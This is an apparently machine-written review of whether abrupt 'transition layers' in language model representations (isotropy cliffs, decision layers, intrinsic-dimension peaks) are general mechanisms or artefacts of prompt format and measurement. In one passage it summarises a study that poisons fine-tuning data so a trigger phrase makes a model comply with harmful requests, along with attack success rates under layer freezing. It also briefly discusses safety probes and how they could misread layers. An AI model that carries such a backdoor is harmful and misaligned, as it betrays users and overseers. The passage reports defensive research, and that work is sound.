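# Sharp Transition Layers in Language Models: General Mechanism or Prompt-Specific Artefact?

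## What is a transition layer, and what would make one a general mechanism?

A large language model turns a prompt into a prediction through a fixed series of steps called layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every piece of the text. The geometry of the model's representations is how these lists lie in relation to one another, including how spread out they are, how many independent directions they occupy, and whether prompts with the same answer end up close together. This geometry changes gradually over much of the model's depth, but sometimes it changes abruptly between two neighbouring layers. A transition layer is a layer at which a chosen measure of the geometry changes much more than at the layers around it.

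The sharp change discussed here happens across layers, within a single pass through a trained model. The literature also uses "phase transition" for different events, such as sudden changes during training or as models grow. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term this way.

In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) studied five open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. They found a sharp transition across depth, which they call an isotropy cliff, where the representations become much less evenly spread over the available directions. The cliff persisted when they rewrote the prompts, and they concluded that it reflects "an intrinsic mechanism of decoder-only model processing" and not a quirk of one prompt format. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what counts as a mechanism and what else could make the measure change so sharply.

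### From prompt to next token

Decoder-only transformers are the design behind most current language models. Such a model first cuts the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, never from those after it. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

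$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector on entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. This running total is the residual stream. Its width never changes, and Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, point out that this makes comparisons between layers more reliable than in image networks whose layers differ in size. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities for the next token.

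The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final token of the prompt. Only this vector can draw on the whole prompt, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Most studies of this kind therefore record just this last-token representation. For a multiple-choice question, the next token should be an answer letter, so the vector must encode that letter by the final layer.

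Coskun and colleagues wrote each question in four layouts. A question about metals would look like this in one of them:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?

Choices:
A: iron
B: mercury
C: copper
D: zinc

Answer:
```

and like this in another, which resembles text for a program to parse:

```
QUESTION: Which metal is liquid at room temperature? || CHOICES: A=iron; B=mercury; C=copper; D=zinc || ANSWER:
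```

The content and the correct output, B, are the same. Both prompts end in a colon, so the vector is recorded at the colon. Another layout puts everything into a sentence or two of prose and ends with "The answer is", so the vector is recorded at "is". Changing the format can therefore change the token at which the researcher records the vector.

A single vector has almost no geometry to measure, so a study needs many prompts. Each prompt gives one point at each layer, and the study can follow the resulting cloud of points from layer to layer. Coskun and colleagues used between 5,100 and 6,000 questions from each of four datasets.

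### Measuring a cloud of points

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies, in order of how much variance each carries. Call the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, where $n$ is the width of the residual stream. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It measures roughly how many directions the variance is spread across. If ten directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, it is 10. If only two directions carry variance, with values of 9 and 1, it is about 1.2 because the weaker direction adds little.

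IsoScore, from Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, measures isotropy, the evenness of the spread. The procedure rescales the list of variances to length $\sqrt{n}$, giving $\hat\lambda$, and takes its distance from a list of ones, which is what a perfectly even cloud would have:

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \hat\lambda - \mathbf{1} \rVert}{\sqrt{2(n-\sqrt{n})}}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\left(n - \delta^2(n-\sqrt{n})\right)^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

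A score of 1 means that all directions carry equal variance, and 0 means that the points lie on a line. The formula looks forbidding, but substituting $\delta$ into it and simplifying leaves

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{n - 1}$$

IsoScore is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a fall in both should count as a single finding. Converting between them also makes the small scores in this literature easier to interpret. Coskun and colleagues put the typical peak IsoScore at roughly 0.012, which corresponds to about 50 directions in a stream 4,096 dimensions wide.

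The number of prompts matters here. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that a participation ratio from a finite sample comes out too low, approximately as

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{observed}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

for $P$ prompts and $Q$ coordinates sampled from a larger population. Studies of language models usually record every coordinate, which leaves $P$ as the worry. With 100 prompts a true value of 50 comes out near 33, and a true value of 20 near 17; with 5,000 prompts the errors almost vanish. Too few prompts would thus flatten a drop in isotropy, on average, sooner than create one. They also make the score noisier. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) treats the unstable estimate of the variances as a basic flaw of the original IsoScore and offers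 a version that steadies it.

Intrinsic dimension is a more local notion: how many coordinates would one need to describe the cloud in the neighbourhood of a point? The usual estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, take the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest, and form the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points are evenly dense at that scale, the share of ratios below $\mu$ is $F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$, so that

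$$d = -\frac{\log\left(1 - F(\mu)\right)}{\log \mu}$$

To estimate $d$, one sorts the ratios, drops the largest tenth, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, and fits a line through the origin, whose slope is $d$. In higher dimensions there is more room just beyond the nearest neighbour, so the second neighbour is barely farther away. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty.

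A low intrinsic dimension does not imply low isotropy. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral extends in three directions, but TwoNN gave 2.01 for this shape because it is still a sheet near any point. TwoNN estimates can also be too high or too low. With more points, the neighbours get closer, and small random noise begins to count as extra dimensions. Facco and colleagues reported overestimates for Gaussian clouds, whereas Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found TwoNN too low on synthetic data of known dimension. Because of these errors, comparing layers on the same prompts is safer than trusting any single value.

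Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers directly. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the representations of the same prompts at the two layers, one row per prompt, with the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

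where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Imagine a table, at each layer, of how similar every prompt is to every other prompt. CKA is the agreement between the two tables. It stays at 1 if the whole cloud merely rotates or grows, and a low value between neighbouring layers means that the prompts have rearranged themselves. It weights directions by their variance, so a change in a few dominant directions can account for most of a drop.

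None of these measures uses the answers. Nearest-neighbour purity does. For $N$ prompts with labels $y_i$, it is the average share of a prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label:

$$\mathrm{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

Coskun and colleagues set $k = 5$. With four equally common answers, a shuffled cloud would score about 0.25, and a cloud in which every prompt's neighbours share its answer letter would score 1.

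The adjusted Rand index starts from clusters that an algorithm such as k-means finds without access to the labels. Take every pair of prompts, and let $R$ be the share of pairs on which clusters and labels agree, either by putting the two together or by keeping them apart. Some agreement arises by luck, so the index subtracts the expected amount, $E[R]$:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E[R]}{1 - E[R]}$$

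The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. Coskun and colleagues compute it once against the correct answers and once against the model's own answers. The second comparison is useful because a model that answers incorrectly may still group prompts neatly by the wrong letters it outputs.

Two other methods test what the vectors contain and how they affect the answer. In early decoding, or the logit lens, researchers apply the output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, and read off the letter with the highest score. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts with different answers, copy an internal vector from one run into the same place in the other, and let the remaining layers run. If the output switches, that vector carried something the answer depended on.

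### Three claims in the word "mechanism"

Calling a transition layer a general mechanism could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the transition occurs at the same layer for every prompt. A stronger claim is that the model performs a particular operation at that layer, such as matching the chosen answer to its letter. The strongest is that the geometric change itself causes the behaviour, so that the model answers well because its representations lose isotropy.

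A sharp transition can appear at the same layer across prompts and reflect a real process in the model without causing that process. Similarly, a kettle whistles at the same temperature every morning because the water is boiling, but the water would still boil without the whistle.

To support the location claim, a researcher has to find the transition layer separately for each prompt format, using a rule chosen in advance, and then compare the layers. An average over formats is not enough, because a large drop in one format can produce a drop in the average. Careful observation is sufficient for this, without any intervention, but choosing the rule is harder. Coskun and colleagues picked their layers by inspecting the profiles and the size of the change in isotropy and CKA, and they list the lack of a fully deterministic criterion as a limitation.

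Showing that an answer's letter becomes readable at a layer does not show that the model computed the answer there. Suppose early decoding fails at layer 23 and succeeds at layer 24. The model may have worked out the answer at layer 24, or it may have done so earlier in a form that the output matrix cannot read, with layer 24 only turning the result into a readable direction. When a researcher finds that a concept is decodable and reports that the network computes it, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. Patching gives stronger evidence. If swapping the last-token vector after layer 23 leaves the output unchanged but swapping it after layer 24 changes the output, then the information that determines the answer reached the final token in layer 24. It would still be unclear which part of the layer brought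 it there, and whether it was the content of the answer or just the letter. Work that traces the computation is rarer than one might expect. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reviews four earlier studies of geometry across depth and finds that none of them connects the geometry to the computation that resolves a specific ambiguity.

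To test whether geometry causes the behaviour, a researcher must change the geometry and, as far as possible, nothing else. This is difficult because the directions with the most variance may also encode the answer. If they do, erasing them would spread the variance more evenly but also remove the answer, so accuracy would fall even if geometry had no causal role. A fair test would even out the variance while keeping the answer readable, then compare the drop in accuracy with that from an equally large disturbance that left isotropy unchanged.

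*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies claims like this using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, which covers what occurs together. The next is intervention, which compares the model's ordinary output distribution $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, the distribution after setting an internal vector $h$ to a new value $\tilde h$. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. The paper argues that interpretability researchers often present evidence from the lowest rung as if it came from a higher one. A correlation between the size of a transition and accuracy belongs on the lowest rung, however strong it is.

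An intervention that has no effect does not prove that its target played no part in the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that large networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. If an intervention disables one, another may take over.

### Artefacts of the prompt and artefacts of the measure

Coskun and colleagues deny that the transition is a prompt artefact. A prompt artefact is a real event inside the model caused by an incidental feature of the text. For example, the model might do something special at a colon that follows the word "Answer". If so, the transition should move, shrink or vanish in the prose layout, so rewriting the prompt is the right way to test for this kind of artefact.

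A measure artefact comes from the formula that turns vectors into a number. Rewriting the prompt does little to expose one, because the researcher applies the same formula to every format and would get the same spurious pattern each time. The main reason for calling the transition general is that it persists across formats. That persistence is evidence against a prompt artefact, but it does little to rule out a measure artefact.

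An abrupt change that looks like a property of the model can occur where it does entirely because of how the estimator counts neighbours. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) examines a sharp transition in estimated intrinsic dimension that appears as the neighbourhood size $k$ grows, rather than across layers. A counting argument predicts that the transition should begin when the ratio of $k$ to another count, $m$, is 1 and end when it is 2. For values of $k$ from 16 to 512, and at early, middle and late layers of Qwen3-8B, the curves fell onto a single line as predicted, with no fitted parameters.

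*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity* (2022) describes ways to raise or lower CKA while barely changing what the network does, so a low CKA does not establish that a layer does anything important. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the usual CKA estimate is also too high in small samples, though that error is more likely to hide a transition than to produce a false one. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that tight clusters are generally incompatible with a high IsoScore, so a drop in isotropy and the appearance of answer clusters may be the same event.

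The standard control is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the usual statistics, found brain regions that predicted emotional situations. The paper's minimal example uses a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier did better than guessing. A correction for multiple comparisons would deal with those correlations. It is harder to deal with effects that are large compared with chance but ordinary for a random network.

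*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) applies this kind of control to geometry across depth. Most of 156 paths from untrained models drifted towards regions of collapse or noise, while eight trained models from five families all entered the same central region and stayed there. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern, rather than the architecture combined with the measure. But the control cannot show whether the isotropy cliff in a trained model is anything more than the sorting of answers, because an untrained model has no answers to sort and could lack a cliff for that reason alone.

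### What depends on the answer

People already choose layers on the strength of such measurements, and they do not all need the same claim to be true.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used CKA to decide which layers to freeze during fine-tuning. They poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. With no layers frozen, attacks on LLaMA2-7B-Chat succeeded 35.0% of the time. Freezing the five layers with the smallest shift in representation lowered this to 17.7%, and freezing the five with the largest shift lowered it to 9.0%. For Phi-3-mini the corresponding rates were 74.3%, 51.7% and 42.7%. In both models, freezing either set of layers helped, and the choice of set made less difference than freezing layers at all. Because Liu and colleagues judged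 the choice by its effect on attacks, the benefit holds whatever makes CKA fall at those layers.

Steering a model means altering its residual stream while it runs to change what it writes. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) divides the depth of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 into three phases, and recommends intervening in the middle phase to change meaning and in the last to change output words. This advice is sound only if the model does different work in the different phases. If a boundary's location were only a product of the measure used to find it, the boundary would give no reason to intervene on one side rather than the other.

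Monitoring depends most on which layer the transition occurs at. Chun and colleagues cite work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read an intermediate layer, reliably separate harmful from harmless content. Suppose a developer trains a probe to read a model's answer just after the transition, using prompts in one layout. The probe can work even if the geometry has no causal effect. But if another layout delays the transition by two layers, the probe will read a vector that does not yet contain the answer, and it may still give a high-confidence result.

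## Which sharp transitions have been reported, and are they the same event?

Researchers have reported abrupt changes between a model's layers, using several measures and text ranging from exam questions to chat logs. Two of these reports probably describe the same event. Most of the others differ in where the change occurs, how sudden it is, or whether the task involves choosing an answer.

### The isotropy cliff

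Coskun and colleagues ran Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, which cover school science, Head-QA, which comes from healthcare exams, and the harder MMLU-Pro. They used four layouts and zero, two or four worked examples, giving 48 combinations per model. Averaged over all the combinations, IsoScore starts near 0.004 (about 17 effective directions in a stream 4,096 wide), peaks at about 0.012 in the middle layers, and then drops steeply from one layer to the next. At the drop, CKA between neighbouring layers dips and then returns almost to 1, and a prompt's nearest neighbours suddenly tend to share its answer. Some of the combinations in the average show no drop at all, mostly those on MMLU-Pro.

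The size of the drop varies a lot between models. In Qwen3-8B, the ten strongest directions account for 37.5% of the variance at layer 23 and 62.7% at layer 24. In Mistral-7B, their share rises from 39.7% to 45.1%, which is hardly a sharp change.

Coskun and colleagues then compared the last layer before the drop, L, with the next one, L+1, using the silhouette score as well as ARI and early decoding. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to prompts with the same answer and $b$ its average distance to prompts with the nearest other answer. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all prompts. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the answer groups overlap.

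| Model | L → L+1 | Silhouette | ARI | Early decoding, ARC-Easy | Early decoding, OpenBookQA | Final accuracy, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 → 27 | −0.02 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.78 | 26% → 68% | 26.6% → 34.7% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 → 24 | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 33% → 96% | 26.8% → 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 → 17 | 0.00 → 0.11 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 47% → 89% | 29.3% → 65.3% | 71.6% |
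| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 → 15 | −0.01 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.39 | 29% → 71% | 25.0% → 50.0% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 18 → 19 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 58% → 78% | 34.8% → 65.5% | 69.4% |

The silhouette and ARI columns are for ARC-Easy, with the correct answers as labels, four worked examples, and the layout that resembles text for a program. The OpenBookQA columns use the ordinary block layout.

All the measures rise in all five models, but some begin rising before the drop. On ARC-Easy, Mistral-7B already decodes 58% of answers correctly before the drop, and Llama-3.1-8B decodes 47%. On OpenBookQA, Mistral-7B's neighbour purity is about 0.44 two layers before the drop, against 0.28 in the other four models, so its prompts have already begun to cluster by answer. The transition is clearest in Qwen3-8B, where early decoding accuracy on OpenBookQA stays at 26 or 27% for three layers and then reaches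 82%.

In the flat stretch before the drop, the output matrix probably produces the same letter for every question. Two layers before the drop, early decoding scores 26.26% in Qwen3-8B and both Llama models, and scores from three different models would be unlikely to match to two decimal places otherwise.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the weak case, only 34.65% of OpenBookQA answers are decoded correctly at L+1, less than half the model's final accuracy. Yet at the same layer, 82% of a prompt's nearest neighbours share the answer that the model will eventually give. The prompts have clustered by answer, but the output matrix decodes the wrong letter for most of them, so the two parts of the finding don't always appear at the same layer.

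The clusters also follow the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones. For Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA at L+1, ARI is 0.94 against the model's answers and 0.65 against the correct answers. The other four models show the same ordering, though both values are low in Llama-3.2-3B (0.20 and 0.08).

Isotropy, neighbour purity and CKA agree partly because Coskun and colleagues picked each pair of layers by looking for a change in all three. They did not use early decoding to pick the layers, so the jump in early decoding is better evidence that something happens there beyond a change in the shape of the cloud.

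### A decision layer found without geometry

One month before the isotropy paper, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, located a transition in multiple-choice answering without measuring geometry at all. They applied early decoding at the last token and ranked the four answer letters at every layer. Let $\bar r_\ell$ be the average rank, at layer $\ell$, of the letter that the model finally chooses, with 1 as the top rank. The hard decision layer is where this average improves most:

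$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_{\ell}\right)$$

With 100 questions from each of four datasets, they placed it at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in IBM's Granite-3.3-2B. The formula picks the largest step, so it would return a layer even if the change were gradual. The result is convincing because the step is large. For Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, the average rank of the chosen letter went from 2.42, which is about chance, to 1.01, and accuracy rose from 26% to 87%. Llama-3.1-8B changed less suddenly. Its average rank went from 2.54 to 1.52, and its accuracy rose from 24% to 63% before reaching a final 80%. Each model's layer was the same across datasets, except that on the graduate-level SuperGPQA questions it was 23 for Llama and 33 for Granite.

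The decision layers closely match the isotropy cliff. Coskun and colleagues put L+1 at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 19 in Mistral-7B and 24 in Qwen3-8B, which has as many layers as Qwen3-4B. Each is one lower than the corresponding decision layer. This constant difference looks like a difference in numbering. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal number the first layer's output 1, and if Coskun and colleagues number it 0, the two sets of layers coincide.

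This is good support for the location, since the two groups used different prompts and mostly different questions. It does not replicate the cliff, because Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not measure isotropy and their models were all instruction-tuned. As of early December 2026, nobody had published a replication of the isotropy result.

### Intrinsic dimension rises and falls more slowly

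Joshi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions and looked at the last token, but they measured intrinsic dimension, in 28 models. In each layer, they measured it in the MLP's output, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream, and in the stream afterwards. In the MLP outputs, the dimension rises through the early layers, peaks around mid-depth and then falls. It changes more smoothly in the residual stream, as one would expect, because the stream also contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so even a very unusual output from one layer is only part of the total.

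In most models, the peak coincides with or slightly precedes the layer where early decoding begins to give confident answers. On science questions from MMLU, the steepest gain in accuracy always came after the peak. But in Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point, so a peak does not reliably indicate that a model has settled on an answer. Joshi and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

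The fall from this peak appears to be a different event from the isotropy cliff. Coskun and colleagues computed intrinsic dimension on the same vectors and found that it declined gradually, with no significant change where CKA fell. Across their experimental combinations, the change in log IsoScore at the cliff had a correlation of only −0.10 with the change in intrinsic dimension. A plausible reason is that the measures respond differently when groups of prompts separate. If four groups move apart, the cloud of vectors stretches along a few directions and isotropy falls, but the distances inside each group, on which TwoNN mostly depends, may barely change.

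Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a similar rise and fall in dimension without using questions. They gave five models 20-token passages from books, web text and Wikipedia, cut off without regard to sentence endings, and recorded the last token's representation. Their estimator, GRIDE, extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours to check whether the estimate depends on neighbourhood size. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 until about layer 20, out of 32. In OPT-6.7B, it was high later, from about layer 17 to 23.

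They ran two controls that the isotropy study lacks. When they shuffled the tokens, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and in copies of Pythia saved during training, the peak grew as training went on. The high-dimensional phase therefore depends on both a trained model and meaningful text, so the architecture and the estimator alone can't explain it.

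Cheng and colleagues also used simple classifiers to test what the vectors contained. The classifiers got worse at recovering input length as the phase began, while their accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning levelled off during the phase. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) confirmed the mid-depth peak on generic text, using TwoNN.

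Cheng and colleagues call this a phase transition, but a plateau lasting a dozen layers is different from a drop between two layers. In Llama and Mistral, the isotropy cliff falls within the later part of the plateau. These passages contained no answer letters for the models to sort, so the overlap in depth does not establish that the two are the same event.

### Models with more than one transition

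A model may have abrupt changes other than the cliff. Coskun and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B show several shifts, both as dips in CKA and as fluctuations in isotropy, and that a transition can spread over several neighbouring layers. They choose only one pair of layers per model, which suits Qwen3-8B better than these two.

Measurements on ordinary text show at least two boundaries. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. For each layer, they trained a linear correction, called a lens, that turns the intermediate vector into one the output matrix can use. They then measured how similar the directions of each lens's strongest corrections were from one layer to the next. Similarity rose, stayed nearly level, then fell, and the boundaries between these phases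 were on average at 20% and 79% of depth.

Their procedure could hardly have found a single sharp transition, because it smooths the profile over neighbouring layers, which blunts any change confined to one layer, and then looks for one bend in each half of the model. The accuracy of the lens is more telling because measuring it required no boundaries. The share of positions at which the lens's top guess matched the model's final choice rose continuously with depth, with no jumps.

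The same experiment suggests why Qwen2.5-3B might be hard to decode at its cliff. In the two 32-billion-parameter models that Lombardo and colleagues show, the plain output matrix recovers almost none of the final choices until the last phase, while a trained lens recovers about 20% of them from the first layer. Qwen2.5-3B's cliff is at 75% of depth, just before that phase starts on average. The model may already represent its answers at the cliff, but in directions that the output matrix cannot yet decode.

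Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, give the most useful comparison because they studied two models that also appear in the decision-layer work. They took 200 chat conversations, kept the 30% of tokens where the model was least certain of the next token, and compared every pair of layers using CKA. Qwen3-4B divided into several compartments, with two large ones in the middle. Llama-3.1-8B was nearly uniform except at its first and last layers. It had no prominent boundary near layer 17, where a measure from the same family dips on multiple-choice questions.

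They also computed matrix entropy, which, like the participation ratio, is higher when variance is spread over more directions. In Qwen3-4B it started high, fell, and then rose to a peak at layer 28. Goel and colleagues divide this curve into early layers (0 to 6), middle layers (7 to 28) and late layers (29 to 35). The borders are at about 19% and 81% of depth, close to the 20% and 79% that Lombardo and colleagues reported. Qwen3-4B's hard decision layer, at 69% of depth, is one of the middle layers.

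Even the direction of the change can depend on which tokens a study includes. Coskun and colleagues find that isotropy is highest in the middle layers. According to the review in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) found it lowest there, and the entropy of Qwen3-4B also dips between its early and late highs. A likely reason is that a few tokens with massive activations dominate the variance when a study pools many positions, while studies that use only last-token vectors usually leave those tokens out.

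Other work puts the largest changes at the ends of the model. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the first and last layers turn a token's vector by nearly 90 degrees, far more than the layers between. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies CKA to the way layers organise vocabulary directions. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B largely completes its first transition by layer 4 and then keeps the same geometry until the final layers. *CAST* (2025) uses a nonlinear version of CKA to divide the layers into three blocks. A search for the layer with the greatest change could easily find one of these boundaries and miss the cliff.

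### Which reports could describe one event

The depths below use L+1 for the isotropy cliff and the published layer numbers elsewhere, so a difference of one layer, about 3% of the model's depth, means little.

| Report | Measure | Token position | Data | Models and depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coskun and colleagues | IsoScore, CKA, neighbour purity | Last | Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B 53%, Llama-3.2-3B 54%, Mistral-7B 59%, Qwen3-8B 67%, Qwen2.5-3B 75% |
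| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Rank of the chosen letter | Last | Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B 56%, Mistral-7B 63%, Qwen3-4B 69%, Granite-3.3-2B 80% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Last | Mostly multiple choice | 28 models, with a peak around mid-depth |
| Cheng and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Last of 20 | Books, web, Wikipedia | Four models, high from about 20% to 63%; OPT-6.7B, 53% to 72% |
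| Lombardo and colleagues | Similarity of lens directions | Many | Web text, code, papers | Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, average boundaries at 20% and 79% |
| Goel and colleagues | CKA | Many, the least certain | Chat | Llama-3.1-8B, first and last layers only; Qwen3-4B, several boundaries |
| *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* | CKA of vocabulary directions, with other diagnostics | Many, for the other diagnostics | Natural text | Llama-3.1-8B, first transition largely complete by 13% |

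The isotropy cliff and the hard decision layer are very probably the same event. Both occur on the same task and at the same token position, and in the closest model pairs they occur at the same layer, allowing for differences in numbering. The event appears to be the point where the last-token vector starts to encode the letter the model will output, with the loss of isotropy being the same change measured geometrically.

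The boundaries at about 20% and 80% of depth in the Qwen models could also be the same two events, measured once with lenses and once with entropy. The cliff is unlikely to be one of them. In the Qwen2.5 models, the later boundary stays a fixed number of layers from the end whatever the model's depth, but the cliff is 9 layers from the end in Qwen2.5-3B and 12 in Qwen3-8B, even though both have 36 layers. Those two models belong to different generations, so the comparison is evidence against a match but doesn't rule one out.

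The strongest reason to link the cliff to answering questions comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Two groups find an abrupt change just past the middle of this model on multiple-choice prompts, whereas CKA shows the main changes near its first and last layers on chat and natural text. If the cliff occurred with any text, CKA should have shown some trace of it in the middle layers on those texts too. The comparison is imperfect, because pooling many tokens could dilute an event that occurs only where the model is about to choose among a few options.

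Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ran one small test outside multiple choice, recording Qwen3-4B at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token of its written solutions to mathematical word problems. The token it went on to produce settled into first place around layer 25, the same layer as in multiple choice, but less sharply, and the next-ranked tokens showed no clear pattern. Perhaps this model tends to settle its next token at about that depth whatever the task, and a short list of permitted letters makes the change abrupt, but four positions in one model are too few to tell.

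## Does the transition stay in place when the prompt format changes?

Coskun and colleagues conclude that the isotropy cliff appears at the same layer whatever the task, the prompt or the number of worked examples. They tested a narrower claim, that isotropy falls between two layers they had already picked for each model. It usually does, but when the prompts are ordinary prose without examples, four of the five models show almost no drop there, even though three of those four still answer more than three quarters of the ARC-Easy questions correctly.

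### One pair of layers for every layout

The four layouts are block (separate paragraphs), compact (the same words without the blank lines), delimited (double bars and semicolons) and inline (a sentence or two of prose). Combining them with different numbers of worked examples and different sets of questions gives 48 conditions per model and 240 in all.

Coskun and colleagues picked each model's pair of layers from profiles averaged over all these conditions, then measured the change in isotropy across that pair in every condition.

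This procedure cannot detect whether the drop has moved to different layers. If the inline layout delayed Qwen3-8B's drop by two layers, to between layers 25 and 26, the change at the fixed pair would be close to zero, just as it would be if the drop had disappeared.

A drop at the fixed pair in every layout would still be informative. Coskun and colleagues chose the pair using the same data they then tested, so a drop is likely on average. But each condition contributes only 1/48 of that average, so choosing the pair this way doesn't guarantee a drop in every condition.

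### Where isotropy falls and where it doesn't

The paper's appendix lists the accuracy and the change in isotropy for each condition. It labels the change as a difference in IsoScore, but the values go down to −0.73, and a score that peaks near 0.012 cannot fall by that much. They must be changes in the logarithm of IsoScore, which Coskun and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. A negative value means that IsoScore fell, whatever the base of the logarithm, but a change of −0.50 is a fall of 39% if the logarithm is natural and 68% if it is base 10.

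These are the results for ARC-Easy without worked examples. Each cell shows the accuracy, followed by the change in log IsoScore at the fixed pair.

| Model | Block | Compact | Delimited | Inline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6%, −0.66 | 93.4%, −0.73 | 92.4%, −0.67 | 93.4%, −0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.8%, −0.39 | 90.1%, −0.29 | 63.9%, +0.03 | 85.3%, +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2%, −0.33 | 87.8%, −0.56 | 83.2%, −0.20 | 79.4%, +0.06 |
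| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.5%, −0.49 | 79.8%, −0.68 | 69.9%, −0.17 | 60.3%, −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.3%, −0.18 | 84.7%, −0.17 | 79.8%, −0.10 | 76.9%, +0.02 |

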